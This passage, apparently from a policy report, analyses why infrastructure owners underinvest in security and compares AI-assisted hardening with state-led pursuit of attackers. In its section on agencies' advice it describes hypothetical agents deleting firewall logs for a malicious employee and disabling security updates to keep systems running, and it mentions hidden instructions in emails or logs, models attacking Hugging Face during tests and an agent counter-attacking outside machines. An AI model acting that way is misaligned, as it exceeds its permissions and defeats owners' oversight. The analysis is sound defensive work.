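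Take p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 90. (Real probabilities are of course far lower.) Screening is worth 100 if the other airline screens and 80 if it does not, and the cost of 90 lies in between. One airline's expected costs are:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 90 | 290 |
| It does not screen | 100 | 280 |

The situation is stable whether both airlines screen or neither does, because neither airline gains by changing its choice alone. Each airline pays 90 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

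The airlines' problem is easier to solve than the waterworks' problem, because the airlines themselves would prefer that both screen. A fine of just over 10 for not screening would make both airlines screen, so neither would have to pay it. The airlines might not even need the government. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that their trade association could require screening, or that airlines that screen could refuse bags from those that do not. A waterworks that spends too little, by contrast, mostly harms people outside the industry, and no agreement among waterworks would make the extra spending profitable.

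Some cases between companies are harder too. If screening cost 150, each airline would prefer to skip it whatever the other did, though both would be better off if both screened. They would then need an enforceable agreement.

Kunreuther and Heal think the incentives are worse on computer networks, because a bomb destroys one plane but one infected computer can infect all the others. If none of a company's n − 1 neighbors has protection, its own protection is worth p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L, so on a large enough network almost no protection is worth buying. With p and q both at 0.1 and L at 1,000, protection is worth 90 with one unprotected neighbor, 35 with ten and about 0.5 with fifty.

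This bleak result depends on the assumption that a second disaster adds nothing to the losses from the first, which fits airplanes better than hospitals. Ransomware can shut a hospital for a week in March and again in June. If losses add up like this, protection against direct attack is worth the full pL to the hospital whatever its neighbors do, so their carelessness is no reason for it to stop protecting itself. The hospital would still ignore the harm that its infected machines do to others.

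### Why hardening and interdiction differ

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways in which people's efforts can combine, using city walls as an example. With total effort, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. With the weakest link, attackers come over the lowest point, so the city's protection depends on whoever does the least work. With the best shot (or best effort), there are several walls, and protection depends only on the highest one.

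Hardening is closest to the weakest-link case when owners share a network, or when an attacker needs only one way in. Varian's result for this case is discouraging. The owner with the least to gain from security, relative to its cost, sets the level for everybody, because the others get nothing from building higher than the lowest point. If owners' costs differ, adding more of them makes the whole system less reliable. (With identical owners the number makes no difference, but a national power company and a small town's waterworks are hardly identical.)

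Some hardening works differently. If an attacker poisons one town's water, the next town may still have clean water, so the damage depends on how many towns are badly defended, and each well-defended waterworks reduces it. This is closer to total effort, so a careful owner's work is worthwhile even when other owners are careless.

Interdiction is mostly a best-shot problem. If one team shuts down the server that a gang uses for all its attacks, every potential victim benefits, and a second team working on the same server adds little, so it makes sense for one capable body to do the work. But if victims had to arrange it privately, Varian's model predicts that only the one with the most to gain relative to its cost would contribute, and it would do too little. That victim might not be the one that could do the work most cheaply.

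There is a good economic argument for the traditional division, in which the state pursues attackers and owners harden their own systems. A state can count the benefits to everyone when it decides how much to spend on pursuit, while hardening needs some effort from every owner. The argument for a single pursuer is weaker if the attacker keeps many copies of itself in different places.

Varian also adds an attacker to the model and compares the ratio of the defender's cost to its potential loss with the ratio of the attacker's cost to its potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. An AI agent that makes attacks very cheap could therefore move many owners from the first case to the second, even if what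 they own doesn't change.

### Where do deterred attackers go?

In the cases so far, an owner who protects itself well has helped its neighbors or at least done them no harm. But its protection can also divert attackers to them. A burglar who sees a deadbolt may try the house next door. If he cannot tell which houses have an alarm, he may stay away from the whole street.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured the effect of hidden protection by studying LoJack, a small radio transmitter that owners hide in their cars. When an owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on and follow the signal. The transmitter doesn't make a particular car harder to steal, and thieves cannot see which cars have one. Ayres and Levitt therefore treated any general fall in thefts as a benefit to other people.

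*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after LoJack arrived, auto theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. Other things may have contributed to these drops, but Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three transmitters in a central city prevented one theft a year. The police also used the signals to find workshops that took stolen cars apart, and broke up 53 of them in Los Angeles alone. The buyer and the insurer together received less than 10% of the total benefit, and Ayres and Levitt's calculations implied that drivers would buy far too few transmitters.

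LoJack divides the work between the car's owner, who installs the device, and the police, who chase the thief. An infrastructure owner does something similar when it keeps detailed records of activity on its network and gives them to investigators after an attack. The records may help catch someone who would have attacked other owners next, so owners probably keep too few of them as well.

In Mexico, the same device was not a secret, because Ford installed it free of charge in certain models in four states and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts to study how thieves responded. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so roughly a fifth of the prevented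 thefts had moved to unprotected cars there. He found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models, perhaps because they were stealing for parts.

Visible protection therefore seems worthwhile even after subtracting the harm to neighbors, at least for cars. Applying this to computers takes some guesswork. A login page that requires a code from the employee's phone is visible, and a criminal with limited time may move on to a company without one. Decoy files and quiet monitoring are hidden, so they could make a whole industry less attractive to criminals. But an automated attacker that tries every owner at once would have attacked the neighbor anyway, so displacement would matter less and the number of unprotected owners would matter more.

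Pursuing hackers can also shift attacks elsewhere. *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* (2008) compares attacks before and after governments took action against hackers. It provides only limited evidence that enforcement reduced attacks from within the same country, but strong evidence that American enforcement increased attacks from other countries. Owners therefore cannot count on domestic policing to make up for weak defenses.

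### What makes owners do more?

A ransomware attack may not by itself lead a company to buy a wider range of protection. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues compared companies that had suffered publicly known ransomware attacks with similar companies that had not, and found little difference in the breadth of their security. Breadth is a crude measure, since a company can become much safer by properly using the tools it already has.

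Investors do not seem to apply much pressure either. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) note in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* that some earlier studies found small share price losses after cyberattacks, while others found no effect or gains. They caution that share prices move for many other reasons.

The most direct evidence on infrastructure owners is a 2011 study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, in which a company's own cost-benefit analysis was the most important factor in how much it invested against risk. This matches the assumption in Gordon and Loeb's model, and it means that a remedy has to change the costs and benefits the company sees.

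The American government's 2013 infrastructure plan stated that by working closely with companies, officials could persuade them to do more than their commercial interest required. A study from the same year found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong groups of companies working on protection. The groups were strongest where a fairly specific threat endangered each member. Companies therefore cooperated best where they had the most to lose, and where external cost was probably the smaller part of the problem. The food and agriculture industry's center for sharing warnings closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and did not reappear under its own name until 2023.

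Nobody can say with much confidence how much these partnerships changed what owners spent. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the Department of Homeland Security did not systematically record whether owners improved their security after it surveyed their weaknesses. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service wrote that CISA and its predecessors had been unable to provide reliable data on whether partnerships led companies to invest efficiently in national resilience, as opposed to their own. In March 2026 the Service still described rigorous studies as scarce. The partnerships may have worked better than the record suggests, but after more than 25 years the government should have the evidence if they did.

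In February 2025 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include many states' chief election officials, praised CISA for the free cybersecurity services, polling place inspections and help with incidents it provides to election offices. Election offices are public bodies, so this praise is weak evidence of how profit-making companies would view such services. The government can also withdraw such help. In March 2025 the Trump administration canceled federal funding for the center that shares cyber threat warnings with state and local governments, cutting its operating budget in half for the rest of the fiscal year.

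Public help may also replace private effort. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by Orszag and Stiglitz on fire departments, which suggests that people tend to invest less in their own safety when the government invests more. This is a reason to prefer help that infrastructure owners get only if they do their share.

An insurer can offer a discount to a company that protects itself, but it normally pays only for its own customer's losses, so it has no reason to reward a company for protecting anyone else. For example, some insurers gave a discount for the LoJack transmitter, but according to NBER it was well below what would have produced the right number of installations. Insurance can even reduce protection if the insurer cannot check what its customers do, because a company that expects compensation has less reason to be careful. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering everyone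 would have better incentives, since it would pay for the damage wherever it occurred.

**Liability.** If the waterworks had to pay the full $50 million, its managers would spend $4 million without being told to. But a small waterworks could not pay that much, and it may ignore damages that are several times what it is worth. Someone also has to prove where the damage began. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators in the Lockerbie case needed many months of forensic work to identify the bag and where it came from.

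The form of liability matters too. If one owner must always compensate another when a shared system fails, the second owner has no reason to take care. Varian shows that in a weakest-link system, where both owners have to make an effort, courts should instead set a level of due care and make an owner pay only if it took less care than that.

In the waterworks example, a government subsidy would have to cover 80 cents of every security dollar, the same as the public's share of the loss, to bring spending up to $4 million. The government would spend $3.2 million to reduce other people's expected losses by $4.9 million, so the subsidy would be worth it. Part of it would be a gift to the waterworks, which would spend only $0.8 million of its own money instead of the $1.24 million it would have spent without the subsidy.

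A binding standard requiring $4 million worth of protection would have the same effect on the risk, but the owner and its customers would pay for it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models companies that protect both themselves and their clients. In its model, a minimum standard works as well as a law that shifts clients' losses onto companies. In practice, unlike a lawsuit, a standard applies before the damage occurs and doesn't require anyone to trace an attack to its source.

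The international evidence favors some compulsion, though not conclusively. A 2019 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that voluntary cooperation does not necessarily give owners enough reason to invest, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies may hide weaknesses for fear of having to pay to fix them, or benefit from other companies' efforts without contributing. Most developed countries add binding rules in some sectors, especially where an accident could be catastrophic. This shows what governments believe works, but it does not show that the rules reduced successful attacks. The American pipeline industry is only one example, but it supports the case for compulsion, because years of voluntary standards did not lead Colonial Pipeline to close its forgotten account.

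Binding minimum standards seem the best basis for hardening, mainly because they apply to the owner who would otherwise do least. That owner matters most in a weakest-link system and is the one partnerships are least likely to reach. But standards need support from other remedies. A town that cannot afford the required measures needs a subsidy, and a regulator that cannot visit thousands of sites needs help with inspections. Kunreuther and Heal suggest private inspectors working alongside insurers. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, likewise recommended a combination of measures that included regulation.

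Cheaper protection, including AI tools that lower the cost of hardening, would help too, but owners would still protect too little. If each dollar bought twice as much security, so that the waterworks' risk became 0.5/(1 + 2z), the owner would cut its spending slightly, to $1.08 million, and its risk would fall from 22% to 16%. The best spending, counting everyone's losses, would fall from $4 million to about $3 million, and the risk at that level would fall from 10% to 7%. The owner's risk would still be more than twice the best level, the same ratio as before.

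## Can owners harden their systems with AI that does not act on its own?

Owners can do most hardening with AI tools that leave every action to a person or a fixed procedure. But most of the evidence that AI speeds up hardening comes from AI agents that found flaws, wrote patches and proved code correct, mostly on copies of software outside any running plant. An owner can install an agent-written patch without running an agent in the plant, so the effect of a limit on agents would depend heavily on where it applied.

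| Task | Can a non-agentic tool do it? | Do agents do it in practice? | What should a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Partly: it can point out suspicious code, but confirming a flaw takes many steps | Yes, on a large scale | Which flaws to fix first |
| Writing patches | Yes, for one flaw at a time | Yes | Whether to accept the patch |
| Testing and installing patches | Yes, with fixed tests and update schedules | Testing, yes; little evidence of installing in plants | When to stop a machine for the update |
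| Proving code correct | Hardly: a proof takes many failed attempts | Yes | What the proof has to cover |
| Separating networks | Yes: it can suggest rules for an engineer to apply | Little evidence | Which connections the plant can do without |
| Rotating credentials | Yes: ordinary scheduled software can do it | Little evidence | Which accounts the machinery depends on |
| Watching logs | Yes: it can flag unusual activity | To some extent | Whether to cut off a system that customers need |
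| Rehearsing manual operation | Only the planning | No | Almost everything |

Rotating credentials means replacing passwords and digital keys regularly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. AI can help by finding accounts that nobody needs any more, which is one of many uses described in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). Such a search might have found Colonial Pipeline's forgotten remote-access account. The agency also suggests that AI could study network traffic and recommend better barriers, or sort alerts so that analysts see the serious ones first. It illustrates these uses with invented scenarios and gives no measurements of how well they work.

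Manual operation depends least on software, and only people can practice it. Colonial got some lines running before the full restart because its employees could operate them by hand.

### Agents that find and fix flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams competed in the final in August 2025. Their systems had to find and patch the flaws entirely on their own, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest. ACTION, a research institute based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, contributed to one of the systems, Artiphishell, and says it combined more than 60 specialized agents.

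Together, the seven finalSystems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the federal health research agency ARPA-H, gives the total as 63 challenges, which matches the 86% and 68% that DARPA announced. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* instead lists 70 known flaws, which lowers the shares to 77% and 61%. On either count, the systems did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%. An owner using only one system should expect less than these combined results.

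A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task, but it counted each successful step, such as demonstrating a flaw or writing a patch, as a separate task. ACTION presents the $152 as the cost of finding and patching a flaw, which is too low. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. This figure is probably too high for a single system, since several teams often worked on the same flaw, but it leaves out the cost of building the systems.

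The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs. They produced 11 patches for these, all for Java. The lack of C patches is a small warning for infrastructure owners, because makers of industrial controllers mostly use C and similar languages, but six cases are too few to prove much. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million for fixing important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

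In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it feared could make large cyberattacks more likely. The first members of this program, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations. Security teams can now apply for three levels of access, according to the program's page (Anthropic, 2026).

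The partners ran the model on their own code as well as on open-source software, so its freedom to act presumably varied between partners. The 10,000 flaws are also hard to interpret as a measure of hardening, because the partners have not necessarily fixed the flaws they found. A small waterworks benefits only when its suppliers fix the products it uses. Access to such models can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

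### Proofs that anyone can check

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing, for every input within stated limits. Testing can find inputs that crash a program, but it can't show that no others will. Formal verification used to take experts years, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

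The project started from existing tests that run a library on random inputs. Software turned each test into a mathematical statement, which Claude then had to prove for all inputs of up to 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

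Claude worked as an agent here, but nobody has to trust it or read 180 million lines, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs among the best uses of language models, since the checker rejects anything the model makes up and the model has to try again. An owner could therefore benefit from an agent's work while relying only on a fixed procedure.

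The proofs cover less than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 test programs and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. They also assume a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of chip that most computers do not use. Errors can also remain in the software that runs verified code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in that underlying software.

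A person also has to choose which properties of the software to prove. A pump controller proven never to crash will still overfill a tank if someone with a stolen password commands it to.

### From a discovered flaw to a patched plant

Few experts could find serious flaws in the past, so maintainers received fairly few reports. Now reports arrive faster than people can deal with them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software within a year. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the outside check, and maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. Some reports were recent, so that share should rise. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

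One of the flaws is in open62541, an open-source library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. When a table of values arrives, the library multiplies the table's dimensions to check its size, and the result can be too large for the variable that stores it. In a 32-bit variable, for example, 65,536 × 65,536 becomes 0. The check can then pass when it should fail, and the program may write data to the wrong part of its memory. An attacker might use this to crash the equipment or take it over.

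Several people have to act before a plant that uses the library is safe:

1. A reviewer confirms the flaw and reports it to the library's maintainers, unless the report goes to them unchecked.
2. The maintainers write a fix, or accept one that somebody else wrote, and release it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once the fix is in the library's code.
3. Each manufacturer that built the library into a controller adds the fix to its own software, tests it on the hardware and releases an update.
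4. The plant's owner finds out which machines contain the library. This is hard unless the manufacturer supplies a list of components.
5. An engineer tests the update, waits for a time when the machine can stop, and installs it.

AI can speed up the checking, writing and testing, but it cannot decide when a town can do without its pumps. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The figure is not specific to infrastructure, and comparable measurements for industrial equipment or small utilities are hard to find. Delays there are probably longer, because operators have fewer chances to stop a machine and often fewer people to do the work. When patching takes 87 days, an AI system that writes the patch in one minute instead of 45 shortens the delay very little.

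Faster discovery could make owners who patch slowly less safe for a while. Once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. A plant that patches once a year may run for months with a publicly known flaw, even though the same report helps a company that patches in three days.

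Some equipment will never get a patch, for instance because its manufacturer has closed. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends separating networks, monitoring them closely and putting filters in front of vulnerable machines to block known attacks. Lee writes for Cisco, which sells such filters, but the advice is sound for machines that nobody can fix. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, makes a similar argument for industrial control systems. These systems cannot install patches within three days, so their owners should first reduce what attackers can reach from the internet. A non-agentic tool is enough for this work, because it can list the exposed machines and an engineer can then disconnect them.

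### What the cyber agencies advise

Around May 1, 2026, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The US National Security Agency's release emphasizes the advice's relevance to critical infrastructure, including defense (NSA, 2026).

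Two of its examples involve work that owners would want to automate. In the first, a company gives an agent wide permissions so that it can install patches. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both, deleting the logs. In the second, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running turns off security updates because they require restarts. Both cases are hypothetical, but neither requires a very capable AI system or even a technical fault, since the problem is excessive permissions in the first and a badly chosen goal in the second.

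The agencies want a person to approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Someone should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The agencies also suggest that before giving an agent a repetitive task, an organization consider whether it could drop the task instead.

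This advice is not legally binding and does not ban agents from infrastructure. The agencies accept that an organization may give an agent more independence in stages as it learns how the agent behaves. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the same advice for agents that defend networks. In its guidance on AI for defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate advises limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". An AI system that can only trigger such actions is close to a non-agentic tool connected to a fixed procedure, so in practice the agencies' position is not far from the proposal to keep agents out of hardening.

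### Control or speed?

A bounded, or non-agentic, tool adds less risk inside a plant than an agent. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or a log file that an AI system will read. A bounded tool may then give bad advice, which an engineer has a chance to notice, while an agent with access to the controls may carry out the instructions.

Responsibility is also clearer with a bounded tool, because a named engineer approves each change. According to the joint guidance, when several agents share a task, their records can be so scattered that nobody can tell which decision caused an error. That would be a problem for a European company director who can be liable for security failures.

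The main argument against bounded tools is that people are slow. Suppose an intruder takes over another machine every two minutes and an engineer needs 20 minutes to approve each disconnection. By the time the engineer has approved the first one, the intruder has ten more machines. Approval can also become a formality. If a tool proposes 300 changes in an eight-hour shift, the engineer has 96 seconds for each and will probably start approving them unread. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI in defense.

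A fixed procedure can solve part of the speed problem by disconnecting a machine in seconds without any AI making the decision. But it reacts only to what its designers expected. An intruder that learns the rule can stay just below the threshold, or trigger the procedure deliberately to cause an outage. A defender facing an attacker that adapts may need both speed and judgment, and an agent is the obvious way to get both.

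But this argument applies mainly to containment. Most hardening happens before an attack, and an hour's wait for approval hardly matters for a patch that takes weeks to reach the plant. Bounded tools are therefore suited to installing patches, separating networks and changing the credentials that machinery depends on. Mistakes in these tasks can stop a service, and an engineer who knows the plant can catch some of them.

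Monitoring logs and containing intruders call for more automation, at least on office networks. Disconnecting a laptop or ending a login session is easy to reverse, so an owner can approve such steps in advance and let software take them immediately. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Shutting down a pump or a power line can do as much damage as the attack, so a person, or a safety system that engineers have tested for the purpose, should make that decision.

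Agents are most useful for finding flaws, writing patches and proving code correct, where they can work on copies and a person or a proof checker can inspect the result. But keeping them out of the plant does not remove the risk. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking skills, and an agent that searches for flaws needs much the same skills. A developer that runs thousands of such agents has to contain them at least as carefully as a plant would. The systems in DARPA's contest and in Anthropic's projects also fall short of a stricter standard proposed by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that the underlying model have no goals.

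Bounded tools also depend on someone to carry out what they propose. A national power company has engineers for this, but a small town's waterworks may have one part-time contractor, who will not get through a list of 200 recommended changes. A supplier or shared regional service that installs the fixes would help such an owner more than a better tool would.

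## Why is pursuing attackers kept for the state, and how is it done?

Good hardening keeps an attacker out of one owner's systems, but the attacker can still try others. Stopping the attacker takes interdiction, which in most countries only the state may do. The usual reasons are that a company might blame the wrong party, damage bystanders' computers, provoke a foreign government, punish people without a hearing or spoil an intelligence operation. Most of these are good reasons for the state to choose the targets, but weaker reasons for officials to do all the work themselves, and companies already do much of it.

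### The ban on hack back

A private victim hacks back when it enters an attacker's computers without the state's authority. The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) prohibits this, and two of its offenses cover nearly everything a victim might want to do. The first is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The second is intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a program or command, where "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. A company that reads files on a thief's server commits the first offense, even if the files were stolen from the company, and it commits the second if it deletes them.

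The act also covers computers abroad if they affect American commerce or communication, so it can protect a gang's server in Russia. It has no exception for victims pursuing their attackers. Unauthorized access carries up to a year in prison for a first offense, or up to five years if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage can bring ten years if it causes $5,000 in losses or affects ten or more computers. People who suffer damage can often sue. Police and intelligence agencies are exempt when they act lawfully.

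Some lawyers think the law is open to argument in borderline cases. Aspen Digital's *So you want to hack back* describes a blanket ban as the prevailing view, but suggests that a victim might have a legal defense for a booby trap that goes off only after the thief has taken it back to their own system. In 2015, the Justice Department advised victims not to try to access or damage a system that seems to be involved in an attack, because "[r]egardless of motive, doing so is likely illegal", as quoted in Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance On Cyber Incidents*.

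On its own network an owner has much more freedom. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company monitor its own systems and run "defensive measures" on them, or on the systems of another organization that agrees in writing. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2020), a defensive measure cannot be one that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to somebody else's system. Aspen Digital applies these rules to common tactics:

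| Tactic | Whose computer does it affect? | May a company do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording all traffic in and out | Its own | Yes |
| Planting decoy files that raise an alarm when opened | Its own | Yes |
| Making files encrypt themselves when someone takes them | Its own | Yes |
| Hiding a beacon in a file to locate the thief | The attacker's | Probably not |
| Setting a file to wipe the thief's computer | The attacker's | Probably not |
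| Flooding the attacker's server with traffic | The attacker's | Probably not |

The legal boundary is close to the one between containment and interdiction, and an AI agent could cross it without anyone at the company deciding to. In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) describe an agent that scans a company's network, detects an intruder and takes countermeasures against the outside computers the intruder is using. The company could then face criminal charges and lawsuits, so it has legal as well as technical reasons to limit what its defensive agents can reach.

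The 2015 act's liability protections expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### How the FBI cleans other people's computers

Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked without the owners' knowledge. A network of such computers is called a botnet. The FBI can ask a judge for permission to enter the hijacked machines and delete the attacker's software. Three operations since 2021 followed much the same pattern.

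**Detection.** Companies often see the attack first. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that hackers were using previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. They had left web shells, small programs that let them back in later. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled computers infected with a version of the spying software PlugX, according to Courthouse News. Hackers paid by the Chinese government had developed this version. The third operation concerned the KV botnet, a network of home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers used to hide the origin of their attacks on American infrastructure. Both government agencies and companies published warnings about those attacks in May 2023.

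**Attribution.** The FBI and its partners then work out who is responsible. The government publicly blamed hackers backed by China for PlugX and the KV botnet. It did not name the group whose web shells it removed in the Exchange case, but the cleanup could go ahead because the FBI only needed to identify the malicious software.

A federal magistrate judge used to be able to authorize searches only within the judge's own district, with a few exceptions. This limit made it hard to act against botnets, whose machines may be spread across the country. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* has let one judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts. It also covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means. The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying but not deleting, so removing malware presumably has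 to count as a seizure. Most of the computers the FBI enters under such a warrant belong to people who aren't suspected of a crime.

The FBI sends commands to compromised machines remotely, but limits what those commands do. The Justice Department said that in the Exchange operation, the FBI copied and deleted the web shells but did not patch the servers or look for other malware. For the KV botnet, the FBI first tested its commands on the relevant router models. For PlugX, it used a deletion command that Sekoia had identified, after checking that the command did not affect anything else on the computer.

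The FBI notifies owners after the operation by emailing those whose addresses are public and asking internet providers to pass the message on to the rest. A provider's message about a router is easy to mistake for a scam, so some owners probably never learn that the FBI accessed theirs.

| | Exchange web shells | KV botnet | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cleaned in the US | Hundreds of servers | Hundreds of routers | About 4,258 computers and networks |
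| Starting point | Microsoft's announcement, March 2, 2021 | Public warnings, May 2023 | Sekoia's discovery, September 2023 |
| Court authority | April 9, 2021 | December 2023 | Nine warrants, from August 2024 |
| Cleanup | April 13, 2021 | December 2023 | August 2024 to January 3, 2025 |
| Time from start to cleanup | 6 weeks | About 7 months | 11 months until the first warrant, 16 until the end |

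Some of the delay was deliberate. In March 2021, companies and agencies gave Exchange users tools and instructions, and owners removed thousands of web shells themselves. The FBI then removed the hundreds that were left, which took four days once it had the court order.

PlugX took longer mainly because of the law. The Record reported that Sekoia could have triggered the deletion itself but left the decision to national authorities because it worried about the legal consequences. It built a website for them in a week, and the technical work was ready for every interested country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected networks and 22 were interested in cleaning them, but only ten did.

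A cleanup also cannot replace hardening. Most of the routers in the KV botnet were so old that their manufacturers no longer issued security updates, and only the owners could replace the devices. The FBI's fix lasted only until the owner restarted the router, which could then be infected again, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

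### Japan's active cyber defense law

Australia's 2021 emergency powers apply only within the owner's network. Japan went further in May 2025, when its parliament passed a law on what the government calls active cyber defense. Police may enter a server being used for a serious attack and neutralize it, even if the server is abroad. If the attack is especially sophisticated and appears to come from a foreign state or similar group, the prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. The government can also analyze data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders to find such servers. The law was to be fully in force by 2027.

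An independent commission, rather than a court, normally has to approve each operation in advance. In an emergency, the police or the military may act first and inform the commission afterwards. They have to consult the foreign minister if a server is abroad.

The American cleanups described above were carried out under a judge's warrant and limited to computers in the United States, leaving other countries to clean their own. Japan's arrangement should be faster against a foreign server, because officials do not have to wait for the other country's police. But the other country may regard the operation as a crime or a violation of its sovereignty, even if a Japanese commission has approved it. It is too early to judge how well the law works.

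### What companies already do

A company can also disrupt a botnet through the courts, without breaking into any computers. It sues the unknown people behind the botnet and asks a judge for an emergency order. The defendants are usually absent, so the judge hears only the company's side. The order can require internet companies to shut off the attackers' servers and hand over the domain names, or web addresses, that the attackers use to control infected machines.

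Microsoft has done this for more than a decade. In 2013 it worked with the FBI to disrupt about 1,400 botnets built with Citadel, software that criminals had used to steal more than $500 million from financial institutions. In October 2020 it obtained an order against Trickbot, one of the largest criminal botnets, on the grounds that the operators had violated copyright, trademark and privacy laws and had harmed Microsoft, its customers and the public. In September 2025 it seized 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, a service for stealing Microsoft passwords. Its investigators had bought the service under cover and followed the bitcoin payments to identify the person in charge. Raghavan and colleagues write that Google began similar work in 2026, with court-approved seizures of dozens of domains from IPIDEA, a large network that routes traffic through other people's home connections.

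These cases come close to private interdiction. The company chooses the target, gathers the evidence and pays for the work, but it needs a judge's authorization to act. The method works only when whichever company or registry controls the infrastructure obeys American courts.

Companies also join police operations. Operation Endgame, which European and American police started in 2024, has more than 30 public and private partners. In November 2026, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains that criminals had used to break into networks and steal passwords, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). One target was Gootloader, malware that spreads through fake legal documents on hacked websites. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, worked with internet providers to find infected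 systems and notify their owners, according to *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (Justice Department, 2026).

### How often do the networks come back?

There does not seem to be a public count of how many botnets return after a takedown, but several of the best-known ones did:

- **Trickbot.** Within days of the court order in October 2020, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 94% of the botnet's critical infrastructure. Trickbot was still infecting computers a year later.
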